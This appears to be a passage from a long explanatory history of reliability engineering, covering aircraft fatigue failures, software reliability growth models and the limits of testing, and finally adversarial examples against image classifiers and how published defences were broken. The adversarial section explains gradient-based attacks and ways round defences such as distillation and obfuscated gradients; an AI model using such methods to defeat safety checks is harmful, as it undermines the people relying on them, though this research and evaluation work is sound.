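The Comet's designers used an approach called safe life, in which the designer estimates how long a part will last and the airline repairs or replaces it before then. This approach depends on an accurate estimate, and the 1954 losses showed that even a careful one could be badly wrong.

Boeing and other manufacturers of the time favoured fail-safe design, in which the remaining structure can carry the load if one part breaks, and barriers stop or divert a spreading crack. The extra structure adds weight and complexity, but safety no longer depends on predicting the life of every part.

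*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains the appeal and the weakness of redundancy. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that two such parts both fail is 1 in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. But a single cause can disable both. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

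The parts of an airframe also share a history, since they have usually made the same flights. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter lost one side of its tailplane while approaching Lusaka, Zambia, and crashed, killing all six people aboard. British investigators blamed fatigue combined with inadequate fail-safe design. A fail-safe design protects an aircraft only if someone finds the first broken part before its backup also fails.

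In 1978 American regulators adopted a third approach, damage tolerance. The designer assumes that cracks are present, calculates how fast they will grow, and schedules inspections often enough to find them before they weaken the structure too much. The method relies on calculations like the one above and on their assumptions, including that a crack will be detectable for a long time before it becomes dangerous.

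### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost an 18-foot length of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, had been swept out through the opening, and 65 other people were injured.

The failure bypassed a fail-safe design that Boeing had tested. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how Boeing had divided the 737's skin into panels 10 inches square, bordered by straps meant to turn a crack aside. If the skin tore, one panel was supposed to flap open and release the pressure in a controlled way. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches. Boeing believed that broken engine blades would cause the largest tears, so its engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised half a fuselage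 150,000 times, twice the intended life, and no major cracks appeared.

Unlike that test fuselage, the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air, and the glue between the overlapping sheets of its skin had not bonded properly. Salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and forced them apart, which put extra stress on the rivets. Small cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes. They lay in a row and joined up, so no single crack had to grow very long. Engineers knew about such cracks, but they had thought that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections.

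The Paris law shows roughly how sudden this is. If cracks 10 millimetres long link into one a metre long (about 40 inches), the length increases a hundredfold, so ΔK rises tenfold and, when m is 3, the growth per cycle rises a thousandfold. By then the formula no longer applies, because the sheet rips.

Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage. From 1998 American regulators required makers of new types of airliner to show, with a full-scale fatigue test, that it would not occur within the aircraft's intended life. In 2010 they also required manufacturers to state the number of flights or hours for which the evidence supported an aircraft's maintenance programme. Airlines may not operate the aircraft beyond that limit. The limit brought back part of the safe-life approach, because inspectors cannot reliably find many tiny cracks before they join.

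### Could anyone have known?

Downer regards the Aloha failure as an epistemic accident, one caused by a well-founded but false belief. He argues that any test resembles real service in some ways and differs in others, so testers have to judge which differences matter. Downer (2019) points out in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that the number of factors that might matter is potentially infinite, but testers can control only some of them. Their judgement also draws on existing theory, which may be what the test is meant to check. Boeing believed that fuselages aged through pressure cycles, so it tested for those and left out salt, time and bad glue. De Havilland made a similar judgement when it treated an overloaded cabin as equivalent to a new one.

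Downer contrasts these epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several minor faults coincide in a complicated system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the faults included stuck valves and a hidden warning light. That exact combination is unlikely to happen again, and engineers learned little about valves from it. In an epistemic accident, every machine built on the same false belief has the same weakness, so the accident will probably recur until somebody finds the cause. Finding it can prevent many others. Downer expects epistemic accidents most often in very new designs, where engineers have the least experience to correct their beliefs.

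However, the argument shows only that no set of tests can rule out every accident of this kind, not whether a particular accident was avoidable. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and concluded that unheeded warnings had preceded them. Downer replies that all working technology is full of small irregularities, and that people can't recognize one as a warning until they know what it means.

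The difficulty of foreseeing the failure excuses the Comet's design fairly well. The makers saw a fatigue crack at a window corner in September 1953, but it appeared so late in the test that it reassured them. They could have tested at the higher pressure that the Air Registration Board had proposed, but the test section had been overloaded, so the results might still have misled them. The decision to resume flights after the Elba crash is harder to defend on these grounds. The Air Safety Board did not know the cause, and told the minister that it could not rule out a common cause with a Comet crash near Calcutta in 1953. Officials knew that they did not understand the danger when they let flights resume, and the passengers on the Comet that crashed near Naples were exposed to it.

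Poor inspection and a false belief about how cracks would join probably both contributed to the Aloha accident. The industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws in their skins that led to cracking, and American investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage. The airline answered that it had complied with the regulator's instructions. Nobody expected the cracks to join so abruptly, but better inspections might still have saved the aircraft.

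A well-founded belief can also go out of date. Downer suggests that the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 was at least partly epistemic, because the plant's flood defences reflected the best earthquake science available when engineers designed them. But he acknowledges that the science may have advanced by 2011, which weakens the case for calling the accident epistemic if operators have a duty to keep up with the science.

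### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Airliners crash far less often than such fallible tests would suggest. Regulators expect a critical system to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate by running a single copy on a test bench would take over 114,000 years. Formally, regulators rely instead on component tests combined with redundancy calculations. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that those calculations cannot justify the confidence people place in them, and that airliners are safe for other reasons.

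Aircraft manufacturers change their designs very slowly. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and new composite materials for decades before putting either into airliners, although both promised large savings in weight and fuel. Airlines then fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, which exposes rare faults that no test would find. Investigators examine those faults thoroughly, and Boeing keeps a volume of design lessons from service for its next aircraft. These practices depend on one another, because experience is a good guide to a new aircraft only if the design is similar. A detailed lesson about one fuselage may be useless for a very different one.

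The industry also tries to collect warnings before anyone is hurt. In December 1974 an airliner hit a hillside near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. They reported it to their company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1976 NASA opened a confidential system to which pilots, controllers and others can report incidents. Staff remove names before sharing the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. This partly answers Downer's point about warnings, because somebody who reads hundreds of reports may see a pattern in irregularities that mean nothing to individual crews.

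Madsen and Desai compared the outcomes of rocket launches with each organisation's earlier record and found that lessons from failure faded more slowly than lessons from success. This gives some independent support to Petroski's thesis about individual organisations, although a statistical association cannot fully separate learning from the extra money and caution that may follow a lost rocket. Rockets remain far less reliable than airliners. Launch organisations have had failures to learn from, but far fewer flights of a settled design than airliners have had.

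Downer's own test case is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which departed from the standard design in its wings, alloys, landing gear and cruising height. Fourteen aircraft entered service, and they made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. He concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. The record supports him, but one crash is weak evidence for such a figure. If Concorde's true rate had been one fatal crash per million flights, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of at least one crash in 50,000.

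In *Rational Accidents* (2023), Downer argues that the methods behind aviation's record are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people believe. In the 2017 paper he goes further, saying that engineers would have to start almost from the beginning to make a fundamentally different design equally reliable. That is plausible for lessons about a particular joint or window, but less convincing for the theory of crack growth, which engineers can use on a ship or a bridge once they have measured the constants for its metal and checked that the theory covers its kind of cracks.

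## Counting failures to measure reliability, 1964 to 1993

Crash investigators learn by studying one failure closely, but from the 1960s other engineers tried to learn by counting failures. If a machine breaks down less often as its makers test and repair it, engineers may be able to use the record of breakdowns to estimate how reliable it has become and how much more testing it needs. They call this fall in the failure rate reliability growth, and their models of it were useful for ordinary machines and programs. But by the early 1990s, researchers had used similar mathematics to show that no practical amount of testing could confirm the failure rates expected of the most critical software.

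### Duane's straight line

In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, Duane (1964) compared several complex mechanical and electromechanical systems and found that they had improved at remarkably similar rates during development. Each time a system failed, he divided its total running time by the number of failures so far. He plotted these averages against running time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points tended to fall along a straight line (NIST, *Duane plots*).

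Engineers later wrote the same relationship as:

N(t) = λ·t^β

N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, λ sets the scale, and β describes how quickly failures accumulate. Failures occur at a steady rate if β is 1, and the system is improving if β is below 1.

For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a system would fail about 10 times in its first 100 hours and 100 times in its first 10,000. Its current failure rate, λβ·t^(β−1), would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 per hour between those points, a tenfold improvement that takes 100 times as much testing. According to NIST, β is typically between 0.4 and 0.7 in industrial tests. A tenfold improvement takes about 46 times as much testing at 0.4 and over 2,000 times as much at 0.7.

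A manager can use Duane's line to notice that a project has fallen behind, but ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* points out that no underlying theory gives the values of λ and β in advance. The line can also bend. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, considers a system with some early faults and a constant background failure rate. Once the early faults are gone, the system's overall failure rate levels off towards the background rate.

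### A model for software

Software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and each causes a failure only when the program receives the inputs that trigger it. Since nobody can predict exactly which inputs will arrive, failures still look random to users.

In 1972 Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda proposed a simple model of how such a program improves. After i − 1 repairs, its failure rate is:

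λᵢ = φ·(N − i + 1)

N is the number of faults at the start, and φ is the amount that each fault adds to the failure rate. Suppose a program has 50 faults and φ is 0.002 per hour. At first it fails about once every 10 hours. After 25 repairs it fails about once every 20 hours, and with one fault left it runs for 500 hours on average before failing. Testers do not know N or φ beforehand, but they can find the values that best fit the times between the failures they have seen, and so estimate how many faults remain.

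Jelinski and Moranda assumed that every fault was equally likely to cause a failure, that each repair removed one fault and added none, and that people would use the program in the same way throughout. None of this is exactly true, but models with such simplifications can still be useful. Tandem Computers (1996) compared nine growth models and found that a simple exponential one, which also treats faults as equal, gave the most stable and accurate predictions.

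Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, were more cautious about relying on any one model. They recommended running several models on the same program's failure data and learning which predictions to trust. They thought developers could often get accurate predictions this way, provided the reliability target was modest.

### Common faults and rare ones

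The assumption that all faults are equal causes the most trouble when a program has a few common faults and many rare ones. Suppose 10 faults each cause failures at a rate of 0.01 per hour, and 1,000 others each cause them at a rate of 0.000001 per hour. The total failure rate is 0.101 per hour, nearly all of it from the ten common faults. Testers would need about 290 hours on average to find all ten, and repairing them would cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, to 0.001 per hour.

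The program would still have about 1,000 faults, although anyone who fitted the equal-faults model to this run of failures might think it was nearly perfect. The chance that a particular rare fault stays hidden for t hours is e^(−t/1,000,000), which falls to one half when t is about 693,000 hours, or 79 years. Halving the remaining failure rate would therefore take about 79 years and some 500 repairs.

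A thousand copies running at once would accumulate 693,000 hours in about a month, as long as somebody reported and traced every failure. This is partly why widely used software and common types of airliner can become more reliable than their makers could have shown before selling them, although customers then experience the failures.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. The times below are in the same units of program running time.

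| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure | Total time divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Reliability was still improving at the end, but each gain cost proportionally more testing.

In 1984 Edward Adams published data on faults in large IBM software systems. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a thousand customers ran such a program continuously, one of them would meet a given fault of this kind about every five years. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repair came from fixing a small number of common faults found early. He thought that once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, a typical user would usually do better to fix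 faults only after they caused trouble than to install every available repair in advance, because the repairs could contain errors of their own.

### Repairs that add faults

A simple sum shows how much imperfect repair can matter. Suppose each repair adds r new faults on average. One original fault then leads to one repair, r further repairs for the faults it introduced, r² for the faults that those introduced, and so on:

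1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

| New faults per repair (r) | Total repairs per original fault |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The total grows without limit as r approaches 1. At r = 1, each repair introduces on average one new fault for the one it removes, so the developers never finish. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams's work as evidence that some large systems get close to this condition. After many repairs, the next one was as likely to make the program less reliable as more reliable.

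Counting new faults can also understate the harm, because a new fault may be much worse than the old one. Suppose a developer removes a fault that causes a failure at a rate of one in a million per hour, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing one that does so at a rate of 0.01 per hour. Here r is only 0.001, but the repair adds ten times as much to the failure rate, on average, as it removes. Most growth models ignored this danger. Littlewood and Strigini saw only one way to become confident in a repair, which was to run the program for a long time afterwards. (Retraining a learned system to correct one error can have side effects too.)

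A change in how people use the program can make the prediction wrong, even if every repair is perfect. A fault that one office triggers once a decade may cause failures every day in another office that uses a different feature. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of the same operating system differed greatly between sites. Engineers could not measure the difference between two settings well enough to predict a program's reliability in one from tests in the other.

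### What a test without failures can show

Suppose that a finished program passes a long test without failing at all. Let p be the chance that it fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly set an upper limit on p by finding the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

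(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is therefore about 0.3 per cent. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 3/t on the hourly failure rate after t hours without a failure. To lower that limit to one in a billion per hour, the figure regulators use for critical aircraft systems, testers would have to run one copy for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

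Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program that had already run for t₀ hours without failing was likely to keep running. They used Bayesian statistics, in which one starts with a stated belief about an unknown quantity and revises it in the light of evidence. Their simplest calculation began by treating every possible failure rate λ as equally likely. A program with rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt₀) of surviving the test, so after a clean test the lower rates become more believable than the higher ones. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over these revised beliefs gives:

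P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 without one (t = t₀) is only one half, and the chance of running a further million is about 1 in 1,000.

Engineers rarely start out this ignorant. They may know that the developers are careful, or that a similar program has worked well. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that their starting belief was unrealistic. They worked out what somebody would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting a further million. In one example, this person had to put the chance at 46 per cent before the test began, so nearly all of the confidence came from the prior belief.

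A good record with earlier programs does not give enough confidence either. If a development method has produced n acceptable programs out of n, and engineers know nothing else about it, the estimated chance that the next program will be acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92 per cent. This calculation assumes that the next program resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs were.

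### Could anyone avoid the long wait?

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached much the same conclusion in a different way. They considered a flight-control program required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the program only just met this requirement, testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

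A reliability growth model does not shorten testing enough. In an earlier experiment, testers removed six bugs from a program, one at a time, and its chance of failing on each input dropped from about 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the last. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and generously assumed it would continue. The program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

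Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program, which would then vote on each answer. If each of three versions fails on one run in a million, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 in a trillion. As with redundant aircraft parts, this calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by giving 27 versions of a program a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one team gets such an input wrong, another team is more likely to get it wrong too. Voting still improved reliability in experiments, but by much less than calculated.

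Knight and Leveson's versions were fairly unreliable, and better programs might conceivably fail more independently. Butler and Finelli explained why tests could not settle whether they do. Suppose three versions each fail at 1 in 100,000 per hour. Engineers who assume independence would expect joint failures at about 3 in 10 billion per hour. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million per hour, a hundred-year test has about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failures. The engineers would probably conclude that their assumption was right, although the system would fail about 300 times as often as they believed.

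The argument is weaker for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a program handles only one input a day and testers can run ten a second, the expected test time is about 1.3 years by Butler and Finelli's figures. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second in normal operation, and testers cannot speed up its testing in the same way.

A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its written specification, but not that the specification covers everything that will happen in the real world. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for some small, well-understood problems, though they could not yet name one.

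Critical software may still be reliable. Before a large outage in January 1990, the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But the evidence came from running many switches for a long time, so engineers could not have had it when the first one went into service.

Regulators worked without such evidence. The civil aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote relied on good development practice and set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could give a trustworthy estimate. *Design for validation* reports that Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitted that his organisation could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320. Britain's nuclear regulator told engineers in its guidelines never to assume that safety-critical software would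 fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to get some of it elsewhere.

### Accidents without a single fault to repair

Growth models are about faults that somebody can find and remove one at a time. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that this kind of repair cannot prevent what he called normal accidents, in which minor faults coincide. He expected them in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, while a dam is tightly coupled but has parts that interact in fairly predictable ways. Perrow thought that a nuclear power station was both complex and tightly coupled.

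The number of possible combinations of faults grows much faster than the number of parts. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts that could fail together and 166 million sets of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can test them all. Repairing the parts involved in the last accident leaves almost all the other combinations possible. Extra safety devices may help, but they also add parts that can interact.

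Perrow also saw a conflict in how people should run these systems. Operators need to use their own judgement when something unexpected happens in a complex system, but tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so they also need strict procedures set in advance. He doubted an organisation could do both, and thought some technologies, including nuclear power, were not worth the risk.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues in California disagreed after studying what they called high-reliability organisations, including air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that some organisations could switch between the two ways of working. A carrier's crew normally follows a strict chain of command, but during flight operations people defer more to whoever knows the job. Even a junior sailor who spots a danger can stop a landing. Crews train constantly,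 check each other's work and discuss small mistakes before they become large ones.

These studies show that good organisation can make a dangerous system much safer than its design alone would suggest. They are weaker evidence that any organisation could do the same, because the researchers chose ones with excellent records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, and concluded that Perrow's account explained them better. But Perrow's claim is hard to test, because he said accidents in such systems were inevitable without saying how often they would happen. High-reliability organisations also tend to repeat the same operations many times, so they have small errors to learn from, which an organisation running a new and rarely used system would not have.

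### Leveson's comparison with steam engines

In a 1992 essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), Leveson argued that software engineers were repeating the early history of high-pressure steam. Computer hardware was improving faster than the methods for writing software, just as steam engines had improved faster than the boilers that supplied them. Boiler makers had added safety devices before anyone understood why boilers exploded, and had not allowed for badly trained operators with a financial incentive to override the devices.

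Leveson regarded voting between program versions as a similar mistake. Engineers had borrowed it from hardware, where it protects against random breakdowns, and were using it against design errors. She also thought trial and error was a proven but very slow way to gain engineering knowledge. Software researchers were inventing many new methods but rarely ran experiments to test whether the old ones worked.

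Littlewood and Strigini's paper helps to explain an important weakness in the comparison. A boiler becomes more likely to burst as the pressure rises, so a boiler maker who does not fully understand explosions can still use thicker plate and keep the pressure low. Software usually has no such measure of stress. A program may handle a million difficult inputs correctly and fail on an ordinary one because of an unusual combination of events. Programmers therefore have no general equivalent of the boiler code's safety factor.

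Leveson thought that engineers, even without a full science of software, could keep critical programs simple and provide protection that did not depend on them. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware safety locks and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, and the company eventually added hardware protection.

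She also compared two computer systems for shutting down nuclear reactors. Ontario Hydro's system in Canada had about 6,000 lines of simple code and some hardware backup, and its engineers could check it using several methods. The system proposed for Sizewell B in England had about 100,000 lines and several hundred microprocessors, which made it too large to check with the more rigorous methods. It also combined reactor control with emergency shutdown, which broke a long-standing rule of reactor design that the two should be completely independent.

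## Adversarial examples and the defences that failed, 2013 to 2026

Software engineers in the early 1990s could estimate a program's reliability only if the test inputs resembled those in use. That condition fails when somebody searches for inputs that the program gets wrong. Since 2013 researchers have done this to image classifiers with great success. They have also published many defences, which other researchers have repeatedly broken.

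### Pictures that a network gets wrong

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a particular wrong answer. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they searched for a change r that made this sum small while keeping every pixel within its normal range:

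c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes to the picture, and c sets the weight of that penalty. The second is the network's loss when l is treated as the correct answer. Unlike training, this search keeps the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the picture.

The search worked on every picture they tried. In one set, the network labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich", although a person could hardly see the changes. Inputs like these, altered slightly to cause a model to make an error, are called adversarial examples.

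Random noise did much less harm than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but about half the answers were still correct. One of the networks had an error rate of only 1.54 per cent on digits held back from training, so the accepted evaluation had not revealed this weakness, which was at the edge of what was then known.

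The same altered pictures often caused errors in other networks. Examples made for one small digit-recognition network raised another's error rate to 20 per cent, while stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some examples worked on networks trained on entirely different pictures, so an accident of one training run could not explain the errors.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" among the possible pictures, which random sampling rarely hits. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, that networks behave too much like linear formulas. In such a formula, the score for a label is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

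score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a small colour picture has 3,072 values and a linear classifier gives each one a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who changes each value by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.03 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.2, to the score. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.17. Changes too small to notice individually can therefore have a large effect when thousands of them push the score the same way.

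This account led to a fast way of making adversarial examples. An attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, and moves every pixel one step in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues also added such examples to a digit classifier's training data, a method known as adversarial training, and the classifier made fewer errors on ordinary test pictures.

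### Why defensive distillation seemed to work

Attackers relied on gradients, so a defence that made the gradients smaller looked promising. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network and then used its outputs as the training labels for a second. A label might now give 90 per cent for car and smaller percentages for other things, instead of just "car". They hoped the second network would learn a smoother relationship between pictures and answers.

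The success rate of attacks fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on handwritten digits, and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to smaller gradients, some of which had shrunk by a factor of 10³⁰.

The final step of a classifier, called softmax, turns a score z for each label into a probability:

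pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

During distillation, the developers divide the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and they stop dividing once the model is in use. If two scores differ by 5 after division by 20, they differ by 100 without it, and the less likely label's probability falls from about 0.7 per cent to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient also becomes almost zero, so it is of little use to an attack program that follows it. But the ranking of the labels does not change, and a nearby picture that reverses it may still exist.

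In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified a standard attack by reducing the network's scores and making two other minor changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of handwritten digits against a distilled network. Their longer paper of the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

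They also explained that an attack can only set an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each one within a stated limit. If one attack leaves 70 per cent of the answers correct, the true robust accuracy is at most 70 per cent, and a better attack might leave none correct. Setting a minimum requires a proof. Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation against the existing attacks, which it disabled without removing the adversarial examples.

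### Nine defences from one conference

By early 2018, defenders were commonly testing with attacks that took many small steps along the gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had been accepted by a leading machine-learning conference and were claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, misleading or unusable. The researchers defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

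The table shows four of the seven. The rows involve different pictures and limits, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defence | What interfered with the gradient | Accuracy under the defenders' attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Colour values changed in jumps | 80% | 30% |
| Filtering or rebuilding the picture first | Jumps and random choices | over 60% | 0% |
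| Random resizing and padding | Random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A very long calculation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten places, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so there is no useful gradient. The developers knew this and designed an attack for such inputs, which made their evaluation look thorough. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation, which was accurate enough to find adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training turned out to be weaker than adversarial training alone, probably because the developers had trained it against their own weaker attack.

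"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing as a defence, tested it against a small, fixed set of random patterns and called a wider attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and the attack worked. "PixelDefend" had also dismissed an attack on its whole system as too difficult and computationally demanding. In both cases the defenders had treated their own difficulty in attacking the classifier as evidence that it was secure.

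Some of the original results contained warnings. Under thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while the direct attack had left it at 80. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack must have been missing something. Athalye and colleagues listed this among five signs of trouble:

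- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

They warned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence as proven sound if it showed none of the signs, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022).

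Combining defences did not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already reported that combinations of weak defences were not much stronger than their parts, because one adversarial example could often get past several of them. Like redundant aircraft parts and multiple versions of a program, the defences did not fail independently.

### Thirteen defences that had passed harder tests

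The main change in practice was adaptive evaluation, which means testing a defence against an opponent who knows how it works and designs an attack for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that hardly any defenders did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three major conferences, nearly all with adaptive evaluations, and broke every one to some degree.

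Many of the defenders had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it enough to their own. Others had set the wrong goal for the attack program. One defence, for example, gave each class its own detector to check the main classifier's output, so an input classified as "dog" also had to pass the dog detector. Its evaluation looked so careful to Tramèr and colleagues that they expected the defence to hold.

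The defenders' attack, however, tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes at once. An attacker needs to raise only the score of the detector for the class the classifier outputs, so most of this effort was wasted. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked one wrong class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30 per cent to 11 per cent. For a second version of the defence, it fell from 55 per cent to 37 per cent.

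In another case, the defenders tested their defence with an attack that combined four goals in one formula, and their code left out a standard step of the calculation. The defence used the same faulty code to decide which pictures to reject. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the formula with a simple search between the original picture and an altered one, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools to break the later defences. Defensive distillation had passed the best tests available in 2015, but competent testers in 2020 could have found the later weaknesses with published methods. The later failures were therefore closer to failures of care, though testing these defences properly was unusually demanding. For any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that blocks only that attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that each defence must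 be tested with an attack designed for it by hand. AutoAttack, the best automated test of the time, only partly defeated two defences that they had broken completely.

Researchers could learn quickly from these failures. All the defenders made their code available, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no system in use that depended on the defences, so the mistakes damaged reputations and wasted time but probably killed no one. The causes were also unusually easy to find, because they were in procedures that people had written. But knowing why a defence had failed did not explain why the underlying network was vulnerable.

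### Training against the worst case

One of the nine defences from 2018 held up much better. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had turned adversarial training into a precise objective:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

As in ordinary training, θ stands for the parameters, x for a picture, y for its label and ℓ for the loss. δ is the change to the picture, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The inner part finds the allowed change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training.

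Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it. Starting from a random point within the limit ε, they took repeated steps along the gradient and clipped any pixel change that exceeded ε. Athalye and colleagues attacked the trained network on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 0.031. It kept 47 per cent accuracy, and they could not disprove its developers' claims.

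The formula states which changes the network should withstand, so it is more than a patch. But it gives no guarantee, since a better attack might find harmful changes that training missed. It also covers only the chosen kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted each model's worst result across all the attacks, accuracy was lower than random guessing.

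### A guarantee based on random noise

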